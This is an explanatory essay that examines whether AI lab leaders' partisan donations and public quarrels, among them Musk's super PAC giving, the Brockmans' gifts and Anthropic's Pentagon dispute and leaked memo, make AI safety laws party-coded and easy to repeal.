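# Do Partisan AI Lab Leaders Make AI Safety Rules Partisan and Short-Lived?

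## What AI lab leaders have done in party politics

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. The best-known in the West are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Since 2024, several founders and top executives of these companies have entered American party politics. They have funded election groups, courted the president or quarrelled with him, and lobbied over laws that would apply to their own products. This raises the worry that voters and politicians will start to judge AI safety law by party loyalty, and that a law one party sees as its opponents' project will not last beyond the next change of government.

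A safety rule is a law, order or official commitment that aims to limit severe harm from advanced AI, for instance by requiring tests, published safety plans or reports of dangerous incidents. It is party-coded when people see it as belonging to one party and judge it on that basis. Pollsters can look for this by measuring the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. If 80 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans favor a testing law, the gap is 15 points. Durability is how long a rule stays in force before someone repeals it, removes its main requirements or stops enforcing it.

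American voters choose a president every four years, and the winner takes office the following January. Every two years they elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The elections halfway through a president's term are called the midterms, and the most recent were on November 3, 2026. One party can therefore hold the White House while the other controls a chamber of Congress. The fifty states also elect their own governments. How easily a new government can undo a rule depends on the rule's legal form. An executive order is a president's directive to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it alone on the first day in office. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Repealing a federal statute normally takes a vote of both chambers and the president's signature, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Donald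 Trump, a Republican, succeeded Joe Biden, a Democrat, in January 2025. The Constitution bars Trump from running again, so a new president will take office in January 2029 whichever party wins.

Federal law limits how much a person may give directly to a candidate ($3,300 per election in 2024), but not how much a person may give to a super PAC. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They date from 2010, when *Citizens United* and other court decisions struck down limits on independent spending, according to the Brennan Center's *Unprecedented Big Money Surge for Super PAC Tied to Trump* (2025). Super PACs must name their donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission. Political nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code generally don't have to, and the AI groups tend to run one alongside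 their super PACs.

### Four kinds of political act

News coverage tends to file everything a lab leader does in Washington under "taking sides". That label covers at least four different acts.

Party giving is money for a party, or for a group that exists to elect that party or support its president. Issue giving is money for candidates of both parties who agree with the donor on one subject. The cryptocurrency industry set the pattern for issue giving in 2024 with a super PAC called Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake rewarded allies in both parties and punished opponents of the industry's preferred rules. Personal praise or attack is a remark about a politician that reaches the public, and it requires no money. Policy advocacy means arguing for a measure, such as mandatory testing, on its merits. It can look partisan if only one party favors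 the measure at the time, which a company arguing for it can't control.

The same person can do several of these at once, and they need not favor the same side. Much of the AI industry's election money is issue giving. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The Center, a campaign-finance watchdog, sharply criticizes that spending but found that the money went to helpful candidates "regardless of political affiliation". The largest donor among the lab leaders, however, has given mostly to one party.

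### Musk's break with Trump and return

The Brennan Center reported that Musk spent more than $290 million to support Republicans in 2024, making him the year's biggest political donor. He appeared on stage with Trump at rallies and, early in the new term, led the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office. In May 2025 he announced that he would cut back on political spending, saying, "I think I've done enough."

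Musk and Trump fell out as Musk left the government, and they fought publicly on social media. On June 27, 2025, shortly after expressing regret over the feud, Musk gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Within days he was attacking Trump's budget bill again and promising to support Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who opposed it. Musk's donation and his posts from that fortnight suggest different party positions.

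Musk and Trump have since reconciled, and in early October 2026 Trump presented Musk with the National Medal of Science. Between July and mid-October Musk gave more than $276 million to help keep Republican majorities in Congress, making him the biggest known donor of the midterms, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, received $158 million of it, in two payments that The News International's *Elon Musk's $158 million GOP donations revealed in new federal election filings* (2026) dates to September 9 ($75 million) and September 23 ($83 million). Another $76 million went to America PAC, Musk's own group, which runs a door-knocking operation, and $10 million went to a group supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate nominee in Texas. These gifts are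 plainly partisan, but Musk has many business interests besides xAI, and nothing in the public account of the gifts ties them to a position on AI rules.

### Altman, Zuckerberg and the inaugural fund

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave far smaller sums as he moved toward Trump. He was once a registered Democrat who gave six figures to support Biden's 2020 campaign and Senate Democrats, according to the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025). In October 2024 he gave the legal maximum to two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, who both later played key parts in the fight over whether federal law should block state AI laws. After the election he gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company he co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the only federal contribution it had ever disclosed.

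During 2025 he gave the maximum to several more Republicans involved in AI policy, including Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that handles most technology bills. He also kept supporting Democrats. In March he reportedly hosted a fundraiser for Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, and his largest gifts to campaigns and parties that year went to a Warner fund ($7,000) and the Virginia Democratic Party ($6,600), according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Most of his giving looks motivated by particular issues, apart from a large donation that looks like a courtesy to the incoming president.

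Nearly every large technology company gave to the inaugural fund. Meta, Google, Amazon and Nvidia each gave $1 million, and Microsoft gave $750,000. These gifts are therefore weak evidence of any one leader's convictions, though a voter may not distinguish a customary gift from a partisan one. Most of the political giving on record for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is by his company. Besides the inaugural gift, Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two political groups of its own, one for California and one for state candidates across the country. Zuckerberg has also appeared with President Trump. On September 29, 2026, he stood with Trump, Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the Republican Speaker of the House outside the West Wing after a meeting on AI.

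### The Brockmans and Leading the Future

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, had little involvement in politics before 2025. His largest earlier political donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Attack of the Fanboy's summary of his interview with WIRED. He and his wife, Anna, later gave $50 million in a single autumn.

Published accounts disagree about where the couple's money went, but the filings resolve most of the disagreement. According to Gizmodo, Federal Election Commission records show that each spouse made one gift of $12.5 million to MAGA Inc. and another of the same size to Leading the Future, a super PAC for the AI industry. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* gives the same totals, $25 million to each group. Fortune (2026) reported that each spouse gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. and cited the Brennan Center, but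 the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) lists $25 million from the couple together, in September 2025. Fortune seems to have counted the couple's total twice.

The second muddle is between what the Brockmans pledged and what they gave. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million, and the Brockmans committed $50 million of it, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence in government, wrongly wrote that Brockman had already given at least $50 million. In the first quarter of 2026, when the second half was due, all of the super PAC's money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in an internal message that he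 and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the distraction the group had become. The message stayed private until the New York Times obtained it at the end of September, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). The couple have therefore given Leading the Future $25 million.

Brockman says his giving is about AI, not party. He told WIRED in February 2026 that AI would be "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created", as Gizmodo quoted him, and that getting it right mattered most. He has also described himself and his wife as single-issue donors, according to InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Vanity Fair profile. This explanation fits his giving to Leading the Future much better than his giving to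 MAGA Inc. Leading the Future announced from the start that it would support friendly Democrats and Republicans, though its preference for light regulation matched that of David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, as Fortune (2025) noted at the launch. Its early supporters included Ron Conway, an investor who had backed Kamala Harris, and Joe Lonsdale, an investor who had helped fund Trump's 2024 campaign effort. MAGA Inc. exists to support one Republican president, so a gift to it is party giving whatever the donor's motive. Brockman may well be sincere, but the public still sees who received the money.

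OpenAI has tried to keep its president's politics separate from its own. In a June 1, 2026 statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, the company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that Brockman acted in a personal capacity, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It also described AI policy as too consequential to be "just another front in partisan politics". The money was the Brockmans' own, but the separation is less clear in practice. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in early conversations about founding Leading the Future, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Gizmodo. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed Lehane about the company's ties to the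 group. In July some of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC.

### Anthropic and Public First Action

Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, put company money into the opposing network. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit started three months earlier by two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. Anthropic wanted the group to promote a requirement that developers of the most powerful models disclose how they manage risks, and a federal framework that would override state AI laws only if it replaced them with stronger safeguards. It also wanted the group to support export controls on AI chips and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company wrote that "these policies aren't partisan."

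On July 21 Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million, for a total of $40 million. It stressed that both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to elect any candidate. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the February gift as support for candidates, because Public First was backing congressional candidates at the time. Both descriptions are partly right, because the restriction covers Anthropic's own dollars, but a group with a full education budget can encourage its other donors to fund election work.

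Anthropic's leaders have also given in their own names, without that restriction. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May 2026 to Public First's super PAC, which may spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Five other Anthropic employees together gave more than $2 million. Amodei had given $5,000 to Biden's 2020 effort while he worked at OpenAI. Co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Republican Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, according to Shultz's *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (2026). Brown's few earlier gifts had not gone to Republicans, and Shultz linked the change to Anthropic's efforts to repair relations with the Trump administration.

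By the standard applied to Brockman, Anthropic's support for Public First is issue giving and policy advocacy, and Brown's check to the Senate Leadership Fund is party giving. Leading the Future and Public First both work with candidates of both parties, and together they spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. It is harder to say whether Anthropic's policies "aren't partisan," because the phrase can refer to their content or to their political effect. Their content favors neither party's voters, and a Republican and a Democrat run the group that promotes them. But Amodei believed the policies had put Anthropic at odds with a Republican administration, and his view became public in early March.

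### The Pentagon dispute and the leaked memo

The quarrel began over Anthropic's contract to supply its Claude models to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, but the department insisted on "any lawful use". After the department's deadline passed on February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said military contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with the company. Within hours OpenAI had its own Pentagon deal. It accepted the "any lawful use" wording while maintaining that existing law already forbade domestic surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). OpenAI later conceded that the deal had looked "sloppy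 and opportunistic" and renegotiated some terms.

That same Friday Amodei wrote a long, angry message to his staff, which The Information, a technology news site, published the following Wednesday. *Anthropic's Poorly Timed Truth-Telling* (Newcomer, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the passage that did the damage, in which Amodei listed what he took to be the administration's real reasons for disliking Anthropic. The company had not donated to Trump, he wrote, while OpenAI and Brockman had given a lot. It had not offered "dictator-style praise to Trump", while Altman had. It had supported AI regulation, "which is against their agenda". It had told the truth about matters such as job losses, and it had held to its limits on military use where OpenAI had settled for "safety theater". Amodei presented party donations, personal praise and policy advocacy as if they were one test of loyalty.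 The memo is evidence of how he saw the administration, but it does not establish how the administration made its decisions.

On Thursday, March 5 the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation, and Amodei apologized for the memo's tone. "It does not reflect my careful or considered views," he wrote, in a post that Axios' *Scoop* quotes. He argued that the law behind the designation applied only to the use of Claude within the department's own contracts, and said Anthropic would challenge the decision in court. He also promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost for as long as it needed. A senior Pentagon official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses.

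The leaked memo may have contributed to the designation by ending Anthropic's chance of avoiding it, but it cannot have caused the threat, which Hegseth made five days before the leak. According to people cited in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026), the White House had been working on a way to calm the dispute, and the leak infuriated the administration and spurred it to follow through. Newcomer and colleagues also thought that publication had derailed the talks. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources or on inference from the timing, so they support only a contributing role.

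The episode changed how people saw the company's politics. Newcomer and colleagues called Anthropic perhaps the most visible "left-coded technology company" in the country and described Trump's opponents flocking to Claude. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense who had handled the dispute, said on a podcast that he did not want a defense contractor designing weapons with a model that might carry its maker's "policy bias". Anthropic's stated limits concerned surveillance and weapons, and neither was a party platform, but within a week supporters of one side were writing chalk messages of thanks outside its headquarters while officials on the other questioned the politics of its product.

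Altman and Amodei run rival companies and had been trading insults for some time, so some of the hostility had little to do with party. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, recalls that Altman had called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising "clearly dishonest" and that the two men had refused to hold hands for a group photograph at a summit with India's prime minister. After the leak, Altman said it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

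### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

Six months later, in September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him, according to the Axios article "AI leaders beg".

The call to slow AI development was policy advocacy, and the leaders' party ties do not predict who endorsed it. Musk was the largest Republican donor of the season and gave the Senate Leadership Fund $158 million that same month. Amodei had apologized in March for a memo that disparaged the president and called Altman's public statements "straight up lies." Endorsing a general call commits leaders to little, and those who agree that development should slow may still fight over any particular law that would slow it.

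## The view that partisan leaders make safety rules partisan and short-lived

Musk's donations and Amodei's memo matter for AI law only if they change what voters, lawmakers and later governments do. On one view they will, and the rules will suffer for it. The argument is a chain of four links:

1. The public comes to identify a lab leader with a party.
2. Voters and politicians attach a party to the safety rules that the leader favors or fights. If a well-known Republican donor fights a rule, for example, the rule starts to look Democratic.
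3. Lawmakers vote on the rules by party.
4. The next government of the other party repeals the rules, guts them or stops enforcing them.

The argument works only if all four links hold, so it is more demanding than it sounds. If each link has an 80 percent chance of holding once the ones before it have held, the whole chain has about a 41 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 60 percent per link, the chance is about 13 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and they cover just one route to a short-lived rule. A rule can also become partisan without a lab leader's involvement.

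### What each link requires

The public can identify a leader with a party only if people know who the leader is or at least have a view of the company. There is some sign that people link OpenAI with a party. Axios (2026) reported that in the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. But the gap also widened for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X, so the conduct of OpenAI's own leaders can't be the whole explanation. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's gap in the same poll was 1 point. That was more than two months after the Pentagon dispute had led commentators to call the company left-coded. The party label may be visible mainly to people who follow AI politics closely.

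For safety rules to become partisan, the label must then pass from the leader to the rules, but a politician can attack a leader without rejecting the rules the leader wants. In October 2026 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Amodei to warn him against alarmism, according to 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a Chinese-language report on several senators' letters. Moreno thought it contradictory to invite Americans to buy Anthropic's shares while telling them its technology might end in human extinction. He also wrote that dealing with frontier AI's risks did not mean pausing development, which leaves room for some kinds of safety rule.

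Some people who want AI regulation doubt that the label passes to the law. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that when a partisan takes up a popular cause, the partisan looks better and the cause looks no worse. For example, right-wing social media users praised left-wing senator Bernie Sanders for criticizing Flock's surveillance cameras, while saying they otherwise disliked him. This shows that an unpopular messenger doesn't always spoil a message, but it is an anecdote, and the people who reposted Sanders with approval are not a representative sample of Republican voters.

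A partisan label leads to party voting only if lawmakers act on it, and a party-line vote alone doesn't show that they did. Republicans might oppose a testing law because they dislike regulation in general. Members of Congress have become more divided over AI. NOTUS recalls that House leaders set up an AI task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats in 2024. When NOTUS later tried to document all members' views, it found them "strikingly partisan." Events other than a leader's politics can contribute to this division. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that top Democrats demanded new restrictions on November 25, 2026, after an Axios story on internal safety alarms at frontier AI companies.

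Finally, the next government needs both a motive to undo the rule and the means to do it. A new president can revoke an executive order, but a statute can survive even an electoral landslide. The morning after the November 2026 midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, by some measures their best result since Watergate. They would still be four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. If a statute can't be repealed, though, an administration can still decline to enforce it.

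The parties also have different motives for revoking rules. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government testing of frontier models. A Democratic president might revoke it in 2029 to make testing mandatory. That would end a Republican rule early but strengthen regulation, which isn't what people who hold this view fear. Their worry applies best to rules that look Democratic and that a later Republican government inherits.

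### Four partisan triggers

Some research has directly examined the middle of the chain, where a new issue becomes tied to a party. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, January 2026) studies AI laws that American states passed between 2019 and 2022. It describes four "partisan triggers", features of a policy debate that can activate party loyalty or suppress it.

One is how the problem is defined. In 2019 an Idaho Republican proposed a bill on the software that courts use to judge whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. The bill originally required proof that these tools were free of bias, and the committee argued about whether racial bias existed. The sponsor then shifted the argument to transparency and dropped the bias requirement. The legislature unanimously passed the amended bill, which gave the public access to the tools' documentation with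 no exception for trade secrets.

The choice of policy tool can also trigger partisan disagreement. In 2019, Illinois lawmakers of both parties voted to make employers notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but some saw it as a burden on small businesses, and a small bloc of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the early agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may have accepted a weak rule as a first step and Republicans may have accepted it to head off a stronger one.

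The remaining triggers are the stakeholders who take part and the policy subsystem in which lawmakers place the issue. A subsystem is an established field, such as insurance or criminal justice, with its own lobbies and long-running disputes. Two Colorado bills illustrate both triggers. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on discrimination in AI-based insurance pricing or asked for radical changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools, and only two witnesses opposed it. It won Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Its backers had combined policing with education, which kept the debate out of the usual fight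 over criminal justice. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of choice "subsystem shopping".

The study's important point for lab leaders is its warning about who advocates for a rule. Jacobson and colleagues write that credible academics can hold both parties' support, while advocates whom people associate with one party, such as civil rights groups and tech executives, can provoke an opposing coalition. This warning comes from their theory, however, and none of their four cases depended on a famous executive. One case even suggests the opposite, that a company asking for regulation can win Republican support. A trade association of bail insurers, whose business the Idaho software threatened, helped draft the bill and promoted it to a Republican legislature.

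The researchers also emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices replied. Of those, 65 percent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 45 percent said companies should have to perform risk assessments for certain AI products. Neither result differed significantly between the parties. The parties divided over how forceful the rules should be. Among Democrats, 67 percent chose formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less willing to expand the government's own AI expertise. On military use of autonomous weapons, 65 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon was partly about such weapons, a subject that already divided the parties.

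The survey is better evidence of partisan disagreement than of agreement, because with roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, a gap of less than about 18 points could easily be chance. The response rate was about 2 percent, so the people who replied may have been unusually interested in AI. None of them were from California, which has since become the most important state for AI safety law. All the evidence comes from 2019 to 2022, before most voters had heard of Altman or Amodei. All four cases are bills that passed, so any bill that partisanship blocked is missing. The four bills concerned bail, hiring, insurance and facial recognition, and none dealt with catastrophic harm from a frontier model.

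### Which leaders push the same way

If a leader's party does affect which party people associate with safety rules, the direction of the effect depends on both the leader's party and the leader's stance on the rules. A Republican-aligned leader who fights safety rules and a Democratic-aligned leader who promotes them should both make the rules look Democratic.

| | Favors safety rules, or has at times | Opposes state safety rules |
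|---|---|---|
| **Linked to Republicans** | Musk: rules look less Democratic | Brockman: rules look more Democratic |
| **Linked to Democrats** | Amodei: rules look more Democratic | No lab leader: rules would look less Democratic |

Brockman fits his cell fairly well. Besides the $25 million for MAGA Inc., he and his wife attended several White House dinners and posted pictures of themselves with Musk and David Sacks, then a White House adviser, according to The Information. His stance on rules is harder to classify. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the super PAC he funds, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to override state laws. It also runs separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates. Someone can oppose state rules and still accept a federal one, but the result is fewer rules for as long as Congress passes nothing.

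Amodei is linked to a party less by money than by what he has said and who has defended him. He once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and in 2025 Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). But he does not favor every safety rule. In May 2026 the administration drafted a plan for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with limited users. After executives of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, the administration made the scheme voluntary and narrower. This account comes from 李's summary of a letter by two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, who drew on press reports.

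Musk is the hardest to place because he fits his cell only some of the time. In August 2024, weeks after endorsing Trump, he wrote that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill", as Fortune (2024) reported. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it the next month. But in October 2025 Musk publicly sided with Sacks against Anthropic. According to the Warren and Blumenthal letter, he and Zuckerberg reportedly took their concerns about the 2026 testing plan to Trump, after which the administration cut the testing window from 90 days to 30. Three months later, Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

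Some Democrats and Democratic supporters outside the labs have opposed AI safety measures. Ron Conway, an investor who supported Harris, became an early backer of Leading the Future. Intelligize's *Consensus Yet to Form on California’s Approach to AI Regulation* noted in 2024 that Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, all California Democrats in Congress, opposed SB 1047 while Musk supported it. Musk was that year's biggest Republican donor, so voters would not have found a clear party line on the country's best-known AI safety bill.

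Musk's case is the most informative of the three. Brockman and Amodei push the rules toward the Democrats, but the rules might have ended up there anyway, because Democrats are generally more willing to regulate business. Only Musk pushes them toward the Republicans, and he is much better known than the other two. If leaders' politics strongly affected which party people link the rules to, his support for SB 1047 should have made AI safety law look at least somewhat Republican. Since then, however, Democrats in Congress have supported such rules more than Republicans have. Someone who holds this view can reply that Musk's support for rules was brief and wavering while his support for Republicans was loud and expensive, so few people connected the two. That is plausible, but it would mean that a leader's money and fame don't link a rule to a party unless the leader also campaigns for or against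 it.

### Sacks's attack on Anthropic

In an October 2025 essay, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, called advanced AI a "real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. On October 14, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

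Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks meant something similar, in which a leading company frightens the government into adopting rules that the company can meet but its competitors can't. Rules can favor large companies in this way because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a company needs lawyers, tests and paperwork whatever its size. A requirement that costs $5 million a year takes 10 percent of revenue at a startup that brings in $50 million, but 0.1 percent at a company that brings in $5 billion. Different laws in each of the fifty states would multiply the cost. Sacks argued that this "patchwork" would slow American companies in a race with China.

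People well outside the Republican Party share part of this suspicion. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, which is scathing about Sacks, says many critics of the industry would agree that the industry's warnings are self-serving. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution.

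Amodei (2025) answered on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 requires only the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would prefer one federal standard but could not wait for Congress. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because the ban offered no federal rule in their place.

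Amodei has the stronger argument on SB 53 itself. The law exempts the startups Sacks said it would hurt, and it requires documents from the large companies. Amodei's reply is weaker against the patchwork objection, since every additional state law adds costs even if each one is modest, and against the fear that light rules lead to heavy ones. When the argument resumed in August 2026, Sacks objected to a regulatory agency, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He said models would wait in line for approval while China faced no such constraint. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants compete well enough under food safety law, and that some of China's AI rules are already stricter than America's, such as those on labeling AI-generated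 content.

Sacks has an alternative, which makes it harder to dismiss his objection as party loyalty. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wants product liability to discipline AI companies. Companies would pay for the harm their products cause, and no agency would have to approve a model first. The weakness is that companies pay after the damage is done, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

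In October 2025, Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and large Democratic donor whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Hoffman was a leading funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk agreed. Sacks then wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" and other AI rules through Democratic states such as California. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, argued that the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left.

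SB 53 deals with safety protocols, not a chatbot's political opinions, so none of this is an argument about the law. Amodei still answered the "woke" charge, citing a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its major rivals. But the charge did activate several of the triggers that Jacobson and colleagues describe. SB 53 is a transparency law, the kind that had passed unanimously in Idaho. By calling such laws "Woke AI", Sacks recast the problem as political bias, which is much closer to the disputes over race and discrimination that had split legislators in Colorado and Illinois. He also linked the laws to Democratic states and their best-known corporate supporter to a Democratic donor.

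The episode therefore supports the second link, at least among politicians, but it fits the first one badly. Sacks attacked before Anthropic had given any money to Public First Action and before Amodei wrote the memo. Amodei had insulted Trump in the past, but an essay about AI risk and the company's support for state laws set off the quarrel. Sacks maintained that Anthropic had chosen to present itself as the administration's "foe" and, Nolan noted, pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. In December Amodei was in Washington meeting Trump officials and senators of both parties (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*), so the label had not yet greatly limited his access.

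Defenders of this view say a leader's party affiliation makes the safety rules they support seem partisan. Supporting a rule can also make a leader seem partisan. Anthropic backed state regulation, a Republican official treated that as a Democratic act, and the company acquired its party label partly because of its policy. If leaders can acquire a party label merely by supporting a safety rule, staying out of elections won't be enough to keep the rule out of party politics.

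## The view that parties and presidents decide, whatever lab leaders do

Sacks attacked Anthropic over state AI laws before the company had given anything to Public First Action, so the policy dispute there came before the donations. On a rival view, this is the usual order. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about regulating business long before OpenAI existed, and they approach AI the same way. The president tells voters where their party stands. Lab leaders need contracts and goodwill from whoever holds office, so they adjust their donations and public behavior to suit. On this view, party politics causes their partisanship, and AI safety law would be about as partisan if they all stayed silent.

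The 2021 survey by Jacobson and colleagues gives this view some support, because state legislators were already divided by party over how forcefully to regulate AI before lab leaders were widely known.

Few voters have time to study how a lab should test a model. They can instead rely on a party cue, a signal that a party or its leaders support or oppose a policy. A president's cues reach far more people than a company's. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, sums up Trump's approach since his first day back in office as building faster, regulating less and beating China.

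A president can also veto a bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with the largest midterm gains Hashim thought possible, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them for an override. Basu thought consensus on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable in 2026, and probably until early 2029, whoever controlled Congress.

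### Do lab leaders follow power?

Altman fits the description best. He is a former Democratic donor who moved toward Trump after Trump had won. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he met Trump on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas in September 2026. Its source stressed that Altman talks regularly with lawmakers in both parties. Brockman's first large political gifts also came after Trump took office.

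Anthropic has had reason to adapt too. It was worth $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public when Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. Open hostility from the White House could have disrupted the sale.

The wish to be on good terms with whoever holds power explains many of the gifts to Trump's side since the 2024 election. It doesn't explain the conduct of Musk, the industry's largest donor, or Amodei, the administration's main opponent within the industry. Musk backed Trump heavily in 2024 before anyone knew who would win, and a businessman with only that motive would have hedged. Amodei kept supporting state AI laws after the administration had made its displeasure clear.

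### Washington's response to the slowdown call

The September 2026 call for a slowdown was a good test of whether lab leaders' politics matter. Musk was the Republicans' biggest donor, and commentators had called Amodei's company left-coded. If politicians judge a proposal by the party of its backers, they should have found this one hard to assign to either party.

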